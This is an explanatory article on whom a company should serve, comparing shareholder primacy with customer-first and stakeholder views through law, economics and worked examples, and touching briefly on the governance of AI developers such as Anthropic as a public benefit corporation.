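# Shareholders or Customers: The Purpose of a Company and the Governance of AI Developers

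## How companies are owned, run and funded

A company, or corporation, is a legal entity through which people combine money and work to produce goods and services, usually for profit. Lawyers, economists and business leaders have argued for about a century over whom it should serve. Under shareholder primacy, directors run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Under the stakeholder view, they also weigh the interests of customers, employees, suppliers and communities, and no group always comes first. Under a customer-first view, profit is a condition or a result of serving customers. The choice affects what companies charge, what they pay and what they do with spare cash. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because some leading AI developers are companies with outside investors.

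### A separate legal person

*Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) identifies five features that business corporations share in every major market economy: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

Legal personality means that a company itself can own property, sign contracts and go to court. If a baker sets up a company to run a bakery, the company owns the ovens and owes the rent. If the baker goes bankrupt over a private debt, the baker's personal creditors cannot seize the ovens. A shareholder with a tenth of the shares also cannot withdraw a tenth of the flour and cash. Lawyers call this second rule liquidation protection. It stops an owner who needs money from breaking up a working business, and it keeps money inside the company until the board releases it.

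Limited liability shields a company's owners from its debts. Someone who pays $1,000 for newly issued shares can lose no more than that, even if the company collapses owing millions. Because this cap reduces the need to watch each business closely, investors can spread small stakes over many companies, which lowers their risk and so the return they demand.

The case for limited liability depends largely on creditors' consent. A bank that lends to the bakery knows it cannot claim the shareholders' houses, so it can charge more interest or ask for security. A passer-by hit by the bakery's van had no chance to set terms. Armour and colleagues therefore doubt that companies need limited liability towards such people, or that society gains from it. This doubt matters most for a business whose accidents could cost more than the company is worth.

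### Shares, votes and the board

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a vote and a right to part of any profit the company distributes. The default is usually one vote per share, but a company's charter, its founding document, can create classes of shares with extra votes or none. Owners can generally sell their shares without affecting the company's contracts. The company raises money by selling new shares, but receives nothing when investors later sell those shares to each other.

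Shareholders vote on relatively few matters. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, they elect directors and vote on changes to the charter and bylaws, mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, and dissolution (Rock, 2020, *For Whom is the Corporation Managed in 2020?*). Only shareholders vote on these matters unless the charter provides otherwise. They do not vote on business decisions such as product prices or the research budget. OpenCasebook, a collection of law textbooks, explains that shareholders do not run the business, though people like to think they do.

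A company's board of directors runs it or at least oversees those who do. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places every company's affairs under a board unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The board sets long-term plans and hires and fires the senior managers, who handle daily operations. Having several directors lets them check one another, and formally separating the board from the managers means that those who propose a decision are not the only ones who approve it.

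Shareholders control the board through their power to replace it. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, for instance, shareholders need a cause unless the charter waives that requirement. The Delaware Code also lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors, or give some directors more votes than others. Founders can use such clauses to keep control after outsiders have supplied most of the money.

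Shareholders' power to remove directors matters less when shares are widely scattered. Rock recounts that American shareholders were so scattered from the early 1930s to the mid-1980s that boards could act fairly freely. Shares have since become concentrated in the hands of large institutional investors, who now often decide the most important disputes. Rock summarizes the resulting incentive as "you work for whomever can fire you".

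### The residual claim

The usual argument for giving votes to investors, rather than to customers or staff, is based largely on the residual claim, which is the right to what is left after a company has paid everyone it owes a fixed amount.

Suppose the bakery takes in $1,000,000 in a year. It owes $500,000 to suppliers and the landlord, $380,000 to employees and $50,000 in interest to the bank. Ignoring tax, $70,000 remains for the shareholders. If costs stay the same and revenue falls by 7 percent, everyone else still gets paid in full, but nothing remains for the shareholders. If revenue rises by 7 percent instead, the amount left for them doubles. Because shareholders are the first to gain or lose from the directors' decisions, they have a reason to care how well the directors manage.

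Armour and colleagues add that a company can promise a worker a wage or a lender a rate of interest by contract, but it is hard to write a contract that protects an investor whose return depends on every decision the company makes. They also argue that investors tend to want roughly the same thing, so they disagree less over how to vote than voters with more varied interests would.

Other arrangements also work. A consumer cooperative gives its customers votes and profits in proportion to what they buy. A nonprofit has no owners, in the sense that nobody may both control it and take its surplus. Large German companies must give half the seats on their supervisory boards to employees' representatives. Some American states offer the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people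 the company affects.

### Fiduciary duty and agency cost

Directors control the money of a company that other people own, so the law places them under a fiduciary duty, which means they must act with care and loyalty for those they serve. In Delaware, they owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, explains what care and loyalty require.

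The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and to keep their private interests out of its decisions. A director who gets the bakery to buy the director's own van at twice its value breaches this duty. Directors also may not make a company break the law for profit, so a director breaches the duty by having the bakery violate food safety law because the fines cost less than compliance.

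The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce it much less strictly than the rules against self-dealing. Under the business judgment rule, they generally will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, however badly it turned out. Directors normally breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent. Even then, a company's charter can excuse them from paying damages, though it can never do so for disloyalty.

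Agency cost is what owners lose when managers pursue their own ends in ways the law does not catch, plus what owners spend to prevent it. Suppose a café manager gives friends free lunches worth $50 a week. The owner spends $20 a week renting a till that logs every order, and the free lunches fall to $10 a week. The agency cost is now $30 a week, made up of $20 for the till and $10 for the remaining lunches. In a large company, the loss might come from a takeover that makes the chief executive more important and the shareholders poorer, while the spending on prevention goes to audits, independent directors and bonus schemes.

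Similar conflicts arise between other groups. A controlling shareholder can steer business to another firm they own, at the expense of small shareholders. Shareholders as a group can gain at the lenders' expense, for example by taking a large dividend shortly before the company fails to repay its loans.

### Where a dollar of profit can go

Say the bakery company has paid its bills and has a dollar to spare. The board has six broad choices.

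| Use | Who gets the dollar | What shareholders may get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Customers | More sales, if customers respond |
| Higher wages | Employees | Better work and fewer departures |
| Reinvestment | Sellers of equipment, builders, researchers | Higher profit later, if the project earns more than it costs |
| Cash reserve | Nobody yet | Safety in a bad year and the means to act quickly |
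| Dividend | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Cash now |
| Share buyback | Shareholders who choose to sell | Cash for the sellers, a larger fraction of the company for the rest |

Lower prices and higher wages differ a little from the other uses of profit, because making them permanent reduces the profit a company earns in the first place. Delaware law leaves all of these choices to the board in the ordinary course of business. Rock stresses that the law does not require directors to pay the lowest possible wage or charge the highest price customers will accept, so long as they have no conflict of interest and try in good faith to promote the company's value.

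Dividends and buybacks together make up a company's payout, and in theory they leave shareholders about equally well off. For example, a company worth $1,000 might have $100 in spare cash and 100 shares worth $10 each. If it pays a dividend of $1 a share, the company is then worth $900, and an investor with one share has a $9 share and $1 in cash, for a total of $10. If it instead spends the $100 buying back ten shares at $10, the company is also worth $900, but only 90 shares remain, so each is still worth $10.

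Taxes or a bad price can upset this equality. If the company pays $12.50 a share, its $100 buys only eight shares. The remaining 92 are worth about $9.78 each, and the shareholders who stayed have lost $20 to those who sold.

A payout changes who decides how to use a company's money, but does not in itself make anyone richer. Shareholders can spend the money they receive or invest it in another business, while the board controls whatever the company keeps. Keeping money can create agency costs, because managers who enjoy running a bigger company have a reason to keep it even when they have no good use for it.

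### Costs that fall on outsiders

Everyone discussed so far deals with the company by choice, but a transaction can also affect people who take no part in it. These effects, good or bad, are called externalities. When someone hires a band for a garden party, they and the band can agree on a fee without having to consider the sleep the neighbours will lose. The standard business example is a factory that pollutes a river.

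The traditional approach leaves externalities to other branches of law. Environmental rules limit pollution, labour law protects employees, competition law keeps markets open, and directors try to make the company as valuable as they can within those limits. The approach therefore depends on how good those laws are. Rock traces the recent revival of the argument over purpose to political deadlock in the United States, where people who no longer expect legislatures to deal with climate change or stagnant wages have turned to boards instead. Armour and colleagues add that a company bent on profit has a reason to lobby for looser rules.

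The question of whom a company should serve is especially pressing for AI developers, because they need very large sums from outsiders and their mistakes could harm people who are neither owners nor customers. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that its first public sale of shares, in November 2026, raised about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, and Anthropic had already raised $65 billion in May. The public sale was the largest first sale of shares on record by initial proceeds, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Investors who pay such a price are counting on very large profits. Yet if an AI system helped an intruder shut down a hospital's computers, much of the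 harm would fall on patients, who hold no shares and signed no contract with the developer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its obligation to balance shareholders' interests against its mission could lead some investors to value the shares less.

### Three questions about purpose

People arguing about what a company is for often conflate questions of law, results and morals. Suppose a company could raise its profits by closing its factory in a town where it has operated for forty years and moving production abroad.

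Delaware law lets the directors either close the factory or keep it open, provided they have no conflict of interest and act in good faith for the company.

One way to compare rules for directors is to ask which would leave people best off if every company followed it. Armour and colleagues judge this by the welfare of everyone a company affects. By that standard, a rule that let shareholders gain $1 by costing workers or creditors $2 would be a poor one. Directors who aim at shareholder value might still do more good overall than directors with broader aims, since workers, lenders and customers will usually deal with a company only if they expect to benefit. Armour and colleagues regard this as an empirical question on which reasonable people disagree.

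Hsieh, Meyer and colleagues (2018), in *The social purpose of corporations*, argue from reciprocity that society has a moral claim on companies because they rely on its courts, use scarce resources that others could have used, and disrupt people's lives as they grow. Libertarians reply that a company is a voluntary association, and that people who have no duty to serve society's goals as individuals do not acquire one by joining together.

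An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A court ruling that directors must put shareholders first is not evidence that the rule makes society richer. Even if a company owes a moral debt to the town, it does not follow that a judge should enforce it. Rock separates out two more questions, how economists should model a company and how managers can best build one. A manager may find that devotion to customers is the surest way to make money, but this useful advice does not help a judge decide whom directors serve.

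Hsieh and colleagues also distinguish what a company contributes to society from what its managers should aim at. Someone can believe that companies should benefit society and that managers will achieve this most reliably by pursuing profit. Hsieh and colleagues think this view relies too heavily on competitive markets, but they also doubt that companies are fit to decide on their own what society needs.

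## The case for serving shareholders

The best-known defence of shareholder primacy is a magazine essay that the American economist Milton Friedman published in 1970. Doubt about whether companies are fit to decide what society needs is central to the essay. Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the dispute over shareholder primacy to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd argued the two sides in the *Harvard Law Review*.

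### Friedman's argument

Friedman (1970), in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits*, starts from the premise that an executive works for the owners of the business and should run it as they wish. Usually they want to make as much money as possible, within the law and "ethical custom", but people who set up a hospital want its manager to provide medical care. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales later used the same premise to argue that companies should serve shareholders' wishes about more than money.

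Friedman's restriction covers only what belongs to the company, so executives may still follow their consciences with their own money and time. They can give away part of their salary, refuse to work for a particular company or resign.

Friedman then argues that if "social responsibility" means anything for an executive at work, it must sometimes mean acting against the owners' interests. An executive might hold down a price to help fight inflation, cut pollution by more than the law or the company's interest requires, or hire unemployed people over better-qualified applicants to reduce poverty. Shareholders then pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages. Any of them could have given the money to the same cause if they had wanted to. In effect, Friedman says, the executive has taxed them and decided how to spend the proceeds.

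Friedman objects to this partly on principle. In a democracy, elected legislatures set taxes, and other branches of government spend the money and settle disputes. An executive who taxes shareholders for a social cause does all three jobs without being elected. Friedman also doubts that executives would do these jobs well. Someone who knows how to make and sell a product may not know whether holding down its price would reduce inflation, cause a shortage or just leave customers with more to spend elsewhere.

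The comparison with taxation is weak because people usually cannot escape a tax as easily as they can escape a company's social spending. Customers and employees can go to a rival, and shareholders can dismiss the executive or sue, as the Dodge brothers sued the Ford Motor Company. Friedman himself mentions going to a rival and dismissal, to show that executives would struggle to get away with social spending. Investors can also agree to such spending beforehand. Anyone who buys shares in a public benefit corporation knows that its directors must weigh other interests, and can offer a lower price for that reason. Friedman's complaint is strongest when managers change a company's aims after investors have paid.

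Lawyers can also object to his first step, that an executive is the shareholders' employee. This is imprecise, because a company is a separate legal person and its board appoints the executives. An argument for shareholder primacy that depended on shareholders literally owning the company would be vulnerable to the same objection.

### The rules of the game

Friedman's doctrine includes a limit that people often leave out when they quote only his title. Elrick and Thies point out that the title's exact wording appears nowhere else in his writings. In the full sentence, which he first published in 1962, Friedman says businesses should increase their profits while staying "within the rules of the game", meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud. A company that hides a dangerous defect from its customers breaks those rules, even if hiding it is profitable.

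The limit set by "ethical custom" is less clear. If a town regards a lawful way of dumping waste as disgraceful, custom would seem to forbid it. Yet Friedman treats spending on pollution control beyond what the law or the company's interest requires as a tax on shareholders. He gives no test for telling a binding custom from a social cause, so this limit settles few disputed cases.

Much apparently generous behaviour passes Friedman's test. A large employer in a small town may pay for local amenities because they attract good workers and reduce theft. Friedman does not object to this spending, though he thinks it is hypocritical to call it social responsibility.

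A common objection to this argument is that it assumes a state able to regulate. Friedman answers one version of the objection, that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He replies that people who say this have failed to persuade most of their fellow citizens and now want to get their way by undemocratic means. This reply is fair if voters have considered and rejected a measure such as a carbon tax. But a law may also be missing because the people harmed live abroad and cannot vote, because companies lobbied to block it, or because legislators have not yet caught up with a new product. The reply is poor in these cases because the lack of a law does not show that a majority opposed one.

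Still, managers are no better at protecting the public when the state is weak, because shareholders can still replace them and less scrupulous competitors can still undercut them. The objection shows that profit-seeking can do great harm where regulation is poor, but a case for giving managers discretion must also show that they would use it to prevent that harm. Friedman was wary of regulators and warned businesspeople against inviting "the iron fist of Government bureaucrats", although he accepted that some matters need political decisions. Anyone who follows him in leaving pollution to the government has a strong reason to want the government to deal with it.

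### Why shareholders may be the best judges

The residual claim supports shareholder primacy without relying on ownership. Part of the reasoning comes from agency theory, the study of people who act on others' behalf. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits this theory with providing the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, asked how a manager's behaviour changes when other people own part of the business.

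Suppose a founder owns a whole company and considers spending $100,000 of its money on art for the office. The founder bears the full cost, so will buy the art only if it is worth that much to them. If the founder has sold 80 percent of the shares, the art costs them only $20,000, so they might buy it even if they value it at $30,000, which wastes $70,000. Investors who expect this will pay less for the shares, so the founder has a reason to reassure them, for example by paying for an audit. Jensen and Meckling use the term "bonding costs" for what an agent spends on such reassurance, and count these costs as part of the agency cost.

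Jensen and Meckling were explaining how companies behave, not trying to prove that managers ought to serve shareholders. They describe a company as a legal fiction at the centre of many contracts, and think it misleading to ask what its objective should be or whether it has a social responsibility. In *Voting in Corporate Law* (1983), the law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argue that contracts cannot specify every decision, so somebody must have discretion over the rest. They would give the votes to shareholders, because shareholders receive most of the gains and bear most of the losses from one more good or bad decision.

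A paint factory could, for example, add a production line that would bring in $3 million a year and cost $2 million in wages, materials and interest, all at market rates. Workers, suppliers and lenders get what they agreed to, and shareholders gain $1 million. Since nobody else gains or loses, society is also $1 million better off. If the line cost $3.5 million instead, shareholders would lose $500,000 and would rightly reject it.

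Now suppose the new line also releases solvent into a river and costs a downstream fishery $1.6 million a year. A filter would stop the damage for $400,000.

| What the factory does | Shareholders | Fishery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a line that causes no damage | +$1.0m | $0 | +$1.0m |
| Releases solvent and pays nothing | +$1.0m | −$1.6m | −$0.6m |
| Releases solvent and compensates the fishery | −$0.6m | $0 | −$0.6m |
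| Fits the filter | +$0.6m | $0 | +$0.6m |

The factory's shareholders gain most by releasing the solvent, which makes society poorer, unless the factory must compensate the fishery. In that case they gain most by fitting the filter, which is also best for society as a whole. The residual-claimant argument therefore depends on a law that makes the company pay for the harm.

Even a good liability law may fail if an accident could cost more than the company is worth. An uninsured company worth $50 million might have a project that earns $1 million a year but has a 1 percent annual chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year. Because of limited liability, the shareholders can lose only the $50 million, so their expected loss is $500,000 a year and the project looks profitable to them.

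Hansmann and Kraakman concede this point in *The End of History for Corporate Law*, their 2001 defence of shareholder primacy. They think limited liability towards accident victims encourages too much risk and does far more harm than good, and they would instead make shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings. The rule survives partly because people who do not know that they will be victims rarely organize politically. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that the flaw is in accident law, but shareholders have the same incentive to gamble whichever branch of law is at fault.

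Shareholders with good incentives may also fail to act on them. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argues that most shareholders are rationally apathetic because a small shareholder would gain too little from a better vote to justify studying the company. The growth of large institutional investors has weakened this objection, and Friedman notes that a falling share price can attract a buyer who replaces the management. Apathy is also a better argument against letting shareholders run a company than against running it for their benefit.

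### One goal or several

Michael Jensen argued that managers should pay out cash they cannot invest well. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), he also argued that a manager with several goals and no rule for trading them off against each other effectively has no goal.

If a board tells a manager to maximize both profit and market share, the manager has no guidance on which to choose when they conflict. Cutting a high price may increase both for a while, but eventually a further cut wins more customers and reduces profit. If the board adds jobs, suppliers' income and clean air to the list, the manager can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever measure improved. Jensen therefore argues that managers should maximize the long-run market value of the whole company, including both debt and shares. He expects this to serve society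 when prices reflect all the costs and benefits, and leaves the government to deal with externalities and monopoly.

People balance several goals in ordinary life, and a board could do the same by setting an exchange rate between them, such as giving up as much as $40,000 a year in profit for each job it keeps. Jensen's argument rules out goals without exchange rates, but it takes a further argument to show that only market value should count. In practice, though, somebody has to choose the rates. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, find that supporters of the stakeholder view generally provide no method for doing so and leave the balance, and often even the list of stakeholders, to corporate leaders.

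Critics also accuse shareholder primacy of making managers short-sighted, but the charge is more convincing against particular pay schemes and poorly informed markets than against the goal of long-run value. A share is a claim on future profits as well as this year's, so in principle shareholder primacy should make managers plan for the long run. If a company with a million shares saves $5 million by cutting research but loses future profits worth $12 million today, its shares should fall by $7 each. Jensen regarded sacrificing long-run value for current profit as a way to destroy value. But outside investors may see the saving and miss the damage. The share price could then rise, and a manager whose bonus depends on it would gain from a bad decision. Making executives hold their shares for years reduces the temptation.

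A distant goal is also harder to check, because a manager can describe almost any loss as an investment. Jensen's single objective therefore leaves managers more room for excuses than its simplicity suggests.

### The claim that the debate was over

In 2001, Hansmann and Kraakman wrote that there was no longer any "serious competitor" to the view that company law should mainly aim to increase long-term shareholder value. They argued that companies should serve society as a whole and that making managers answer only to shareholders is the best way to achieve this. They did not claim that shareholders matter more than other people, but they left the protection of everyone else to contracts and other branches of law.

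Hansmann and Kraakman rely heavily on the failure of three alternatives. American writers from the 1930s to the 1960s hoped that professional managers would serve the public interest impartially, and even Berle came to accept this idea. Hansmann and Kraakman think the collapse of the conglomerates, groups of unrelated businesses, discredited it in the 1970s and 1980s. A plan to extend Germany's system of worker representation on boards across Europe never became law. France and Japan relied on state guidance, which lost much of its appeal after Japanese companies faltered in the 1990s. Hansmann and Kraakman see the stakeholder view as a new version of the first two models. If directors must look after everyone, managers gain freedom to pursue their own interests. The board has to settle conflicts between the groups if each elects its own directors.

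Hansmann and Kraakman admit that contracts alone protect workers imperfectly. An employee who has spent ten years learning one company's systems may be unable to use that knowledge elsewhere, and the company can exploit this when it sets pay. They still expect union bargaining and labour law to work better than giving employees votes on the board, because employees' interests differ too much for them to govern well together.

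Hansmann and Kraakman's economic evidence is thinner. They compare America's strong growth with weaker growth in Germany, Japan and France, but acknowledge that only fifteen years earlier many observers thought Japanese and German companies were winning. They explain that American companies of that period served managers, and that shareholder-oriented companies began to compete widely only in the late 1980s. This leaves little more than a decade of evidence, and the countries differed in many ways besides company law. Success in the market also doesn't prove that a company is well run, because, as Hansmann and Kraakman note, a company that accepts poor returns can undercut a more efficient rival and take its customers.

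Hansmann and Kraakman (2012) later called their own title "hyperbolic". Looking back at their essay, *The Goals of the Corporation and the Limits of the Law* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog described corporate purpose as increasingly open and contested, partly because of companies' own statements.

### The Business Roundtable's promise

The most famous of those statements came from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In 1997 it said that directors' "paramount duty" was to stockholders, and that treating employees and customers well served stockholders in the long run. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement expressing a "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders", and the Roundtable said it was moving away from shareholder primacy. Reuters called the statement "a bombshell", according to Fortune (2021), while Zingales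 dismissed it as "a marketing ploy with no real bite".

Bebchuk and Tallarita tested the statement by asking companies who had approved the decision to sign it. Boards normally vote on major changes of strategy, so a real change of purpose should have gone to the board. The researchers contacted 173 companies whose chief executives had signed, and 48 gave a clear answer. Only one reported board approval. At the other 47, the chief executive had approved the decision without a board vote, although two of these companies mentioned consulting the board. Most companies did not answer, so the exact proportion is uncertain, but those whose boards had approved the statement had little reason to hide it.

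The Roundtable's examples also required little of its members. In two of them, it called for government action, on the federal minimum wage and on financial aid for part-time students. The others, apprenticeships and an end to quarterly profit forecasts, could easily benefit shareholders. The Roundtable also said that all stakeholders' interests are inseparable in the long term. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that if this were true, a company that served its shareholders would automatically do the best it could for everyone else, and the new purpose would change nothing.

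*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) is a follow-up based on more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had joined the original statement. Two years after the statement, most still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first, including a majority of those that had updated their guidelines in the meantime. Shareholders at 26 of the companies had submitted proposals about carrying out the statement. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said explicitly that signing had not required any change. The companies continued to pay directors in ways that tied their interests to shareholder value, and none based that pay on measures of stakeholders' welfare.

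Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was "mostly for show". They studied documents that record companies' formal commitments, so they cannot rule out that some companies raised wages or cut pollution without rewriting their guidelines. Some signatories also said they had treated stakeholders well all along. JPMorgan, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable at the time, told shareholders it had followed the statement's principles before the Roundtable published them. That would explain why the companies changed so little, but it would also mean the promise gave employees and customers nothing new.

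Bebchuk and Tallarita describe themselves as friends of stakeholders. They want labour laws, consumer protection and carbon taxes, and expect executives to do little for stakeholders because their pay and jobs depend on shareholders. They also fear that promises like the Roundtable's will shield managers from criticism by shareholders and persuade the public that new laws are unnecessary. The second effect is harder to show than the missing board votes, because nobody can observe the laws that legislatures would otherwise have passed.

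## The case for serving customers and other stakeholders

Critics of shareholder primacy disagree about what should replace it. Some would put customers first, while others would weigh the interests of all stakeholders, and the two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. For example, a supermarket that lowers its prices by paying farmers and cashiers less may be putting its customers first, but a board that weighed everyone's interests might refuse.

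### A purpose outside the business

Peter Drucker, a writer on management, gave the customer-first view its best-known wording in *The Practice of Management* (1954). He wrote that the only valid definition of a business's purpose is "to create a customer". He reasoned that because a business is part of society, its purpose must lie outside the business, in society. Customers keep it alive by paying for what it makes, and society lets it control labour and materials so that it can supply them. Drucker thought a business needs profit to survive, but that profit is not its purpose.

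Defenders of shareholder primacy such as Hansmann and Kraakman also want companies to benefit society, so Drucker still has to show that managers should aim directly at serving customers. His premise that society entrusts resources to companies for its own benefit may also support goals beyond serving customers, since society presumably cares about clean rivers as well as the supply of goods.

### Martin's customer capitalism

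In *The Age of Customer Capitalism*, Roger Martin (2010), then dean of the University of Toronto's business school, proposed that companies should maximize customer satisfaction while ensuring that shareholders earn an acceptable return for the risk they take. He agreed with Jensen that nobody can maximize two things at once. For example, an oil refinery cannot get both the most money and the most heating oil out of the same barrel, so it has to maximize one and set a minimum for the other.

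Martin chose customers as the goal because he thought managers could not keep raising shareholder value. Share prices depend mostly on what investors expect. In the decade before he wrote, large American companies traded at an average of 27 times their yearly earnings, so one year's earnings equaled less than 4 percent of the price. To raise the price, a chief executive has to raise those expectations, and nobody can do that forever. Martin's main example is General Electric, whose market value rose from $13 billion to $484 billion under Jack Welch, largely through the growth of its finance business. In 2009, eight years after Welch retired, huge losses in that business helped bring the company's value down to $75 billion for a time.

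Like the charge of short-sightedness, this argument is a stronger objection to certain pay schemes than to Jensen's goal of long-run value. A company can perform as well as possible while its share price stays flat.

Martin also compared shareholders' returns in two periods. From 1933 to 1976, when professional managers supposedly neglected shareholders, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 7.6 percent a year after inflation. From 1977 to 2008, when companies embraced shareholder value, it returned 5.9 percent. Over 32 years, $1,000 grows to about $10,400 at the higher rate and $6,300 at the lower one.

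The result depends heavily on the dates. The earlier era begins near the bottom of the Great Depression, and the later one ends in the middle of a financial crisis. Martin admitted that other dates could make the two eras equal. In The Globe and Mail's *Flawed economic theories are destroying American capitalism* (2011), he extended the later era to the end of 2010, and the gap shrank from 1.7 percentage points to 1. More importantly, companies before 1977 were not putting customers first, and by Martin's account their managers were in charge. His figures cast doubt on the claim that shareholder primacy made shareholders richer, but they provide little evidence of what customer-first companies would have achieved.

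His comparison of individual companies is more relevant. Johnson & Johnson's statement of principles has put customers first and stockholders last since 1943, and Procter & Gamble describes shareholders' prosperity as a result of serving consumers. After Welch took over General Electric in 1981, its shareholders earned 12.3 percent a year, compared with 14.5 percent at Johnson & Johnson and 15.2 percent at Procter & Gamble. Coca-Cola, another company Martin considered devoted to shareholder value, did about as well as the two customer-first companies over a similar period.

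Martin picked these companies after they had succeeded, so they cannot show how often the approach fails. He also praised the maker of the BlackBerry phone, where any manager who mentioned the share price at work had to buy doughnuts for the whole company. Within a few years, most of its customers had switched to iPhones and Android phones.

### When a price cut pays for itself

Suppose an online shop sells 100,000 kettles a year at $20 each. Each kettle costs the shop $15, leaving $500,000 a year for shareholders. The shop then cuts the price to $19, and sales rise to 110,000 in the first year. It makes $4 on each kettle, so profit falls to $440,000. The customers who would have paid $20 save a total of $100,000, while shareholders lose $60,000. The shop would have to sell 125,000 kettles a year to earn as much as before.

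The cut may still pay off if satisfied customers come back and tell their friends. The table assumes that sales keep rising by 10,000 a year, and that they would have stayed at 100,000 without the cut.

| Year | Kettles sold | Profit | Change from the cut | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110,000 | $440,000 | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| 2 | 120,000 | $480,000 | −$20,000 | −$80,000 |
| 3 | 130,000 | $520,000 | +$20,000 | −$60,000 |
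| 4 | 140,000 | $560,000 | +$60,000 | $0 |
| 5 | 150,000 | $600,000 | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |

Shareholders earn more each year from the third year onwards and recover their losses by the end of the fourth. If they could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere, they come out ahead only in the fifth year.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, described this problem in the company's *2005 Letter to Shareholders*. Amazon could predict fairly accurately how many more items it would sell that week or that quarter if it cut a price, and the extra sales almost never made up for the lower price. It could not calculate the effect of cutting prices steadily for five or ten years. But Bezos judged that doing so would start a "virtuous cycle" and eventually bring in much more cash.

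Shareholders may wait a long time to find out whether such a judgment is right. *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001) reported that Amazon had scored 84 on an American index of customer satisfaction, which he had heard was a record for a service company. Amazon's share price was much lower than a year earlier. In 2024, Amazon made an operating profit of $68.6 billion. That figure includes profit from renting out computing power, so it does not measure how much low retail prices contributed.

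Sometimes the gap never closes. If rival shops match the $19 price, our shop's sales might settle at 105,000 kettles and its profit at $420,000. The lower price would then permanently benefit customers at shareholders' expense. The gap is most likely to close when customers stay loyal, costs fall as sales grow, and rivals cannot easily copy the cut. In those conditions, a patient board that cared only about shareholders would also cut the price, so putting customers first leads to a different decision only when shareholders never get their money back.

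Martin's rule would then depend on what counts as an acceptable return. Suppose the kettle shop's shareholders originally put in $3 million and could earn 10 percent on investments of similar risk. A profit of $420,000 is 14 percent of what they put in, so the rule seems to allow the price cut. But investors who expected $500,000 a year forever would have paid $5 million for the shares. For them, $420,000 is an 8.4 percent return, so the rule seems to forbid the cut. Martin did not settle whether to measure the return against the original investment or the current share price. If it is measured against the share price, his rule gives customers little more than shareholder primacy would.

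### Is customer service only a means to profit?

A critic could cite Bezos's letters to argue that customer-first companies are really serving their shareholders. In 1997 he called long-term shareholder value a fundamental measure of Amazon's success, and in 2005 he said the best way to create it was to start with the customer. According to Harvard Business Review, Martin was not disputing Friedman's basic claim either.

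In The Customer Confidential Podcast's *Want to Increase Shareholder Value?*, Martin compares shareholder value to happiness, which people will probably miss if they pursue it directly but find if they try to live a good life. The comparison is useful because managers often cannot calculate what good service will earn. Bezos would have made almost no price cuts if he had approved only those that Amazon's data showed to be profitable.

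Martin's favourite case is from 1982, when seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson, that someone had tampered with. The company recalled the capsules nationwide, although the government had not demanded it and Tylenol brought in a fifth of the company's profits. Sales collapsed, but customers became more loyal once the company introduced tamper-resistant packaging. Martin credits the company's written principles. A company devoted to long-run profit might have done the same to save the brand, but Johnson & Johnson's managers had less to debate because they already knew that customers came first.

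Customer focus can therefore be a distinct way of making decisions even if shareholders benefit in the end. But Martin's own examples show how close it can be to shareholder primacy. He admired how Procter & Gamble paid its chief executive, A.G. Lafley, who received about 90 percent of his pay in shares and options. Some of those shares would vest over ten years, starting a year after he retired. Lafley tied other executives' bonuses to sales growth, profit margins and the efficient use of capital. None of these criteria measures customer satisfaction, and Jensen could have approved of the whole scheme.

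If a company serves customers only because doing so enriches shareholders, it has no reason to serve them when it doesn't. In the opening letter of Amazon's 2012 *Annual Report*, Bezos answered an observer who had called the company a charity run by investors for the benefit of consumers. He wrote that the interests of customers and shareholders align in the long term. That prediction fails for the kettle shop whose rivals match its prices. Drucker's argument still applies to the shop, because he did not think that a company exists to earn as much as it can.

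### Dodd and Berle

The stakeholder view grew out of a worry about managers' power over everyone who depends on a large company. In 1931, the lawyer Adolf Berle opened his exchange with Merrick Dodd by arguing that managers must always use that power "for the ratable benefit of all the shareholders" (quoted in TriplePundit, 2015), that is, in proportion to their holdings. Berle mainly wanted to stop managers from enriching themselves.

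Dodd (1932), in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, supported that aim but thought the public was coming to see a company as having "a social service as well as a profit-making function". He argued that the law allows business mainly because business serves the community, and that the law already made railways charge reasonable rates and treat all customers alike. In most other industries, lawmakers assumed that competition protected customers, but they had begun to protect employees, who had much less bargaining power.

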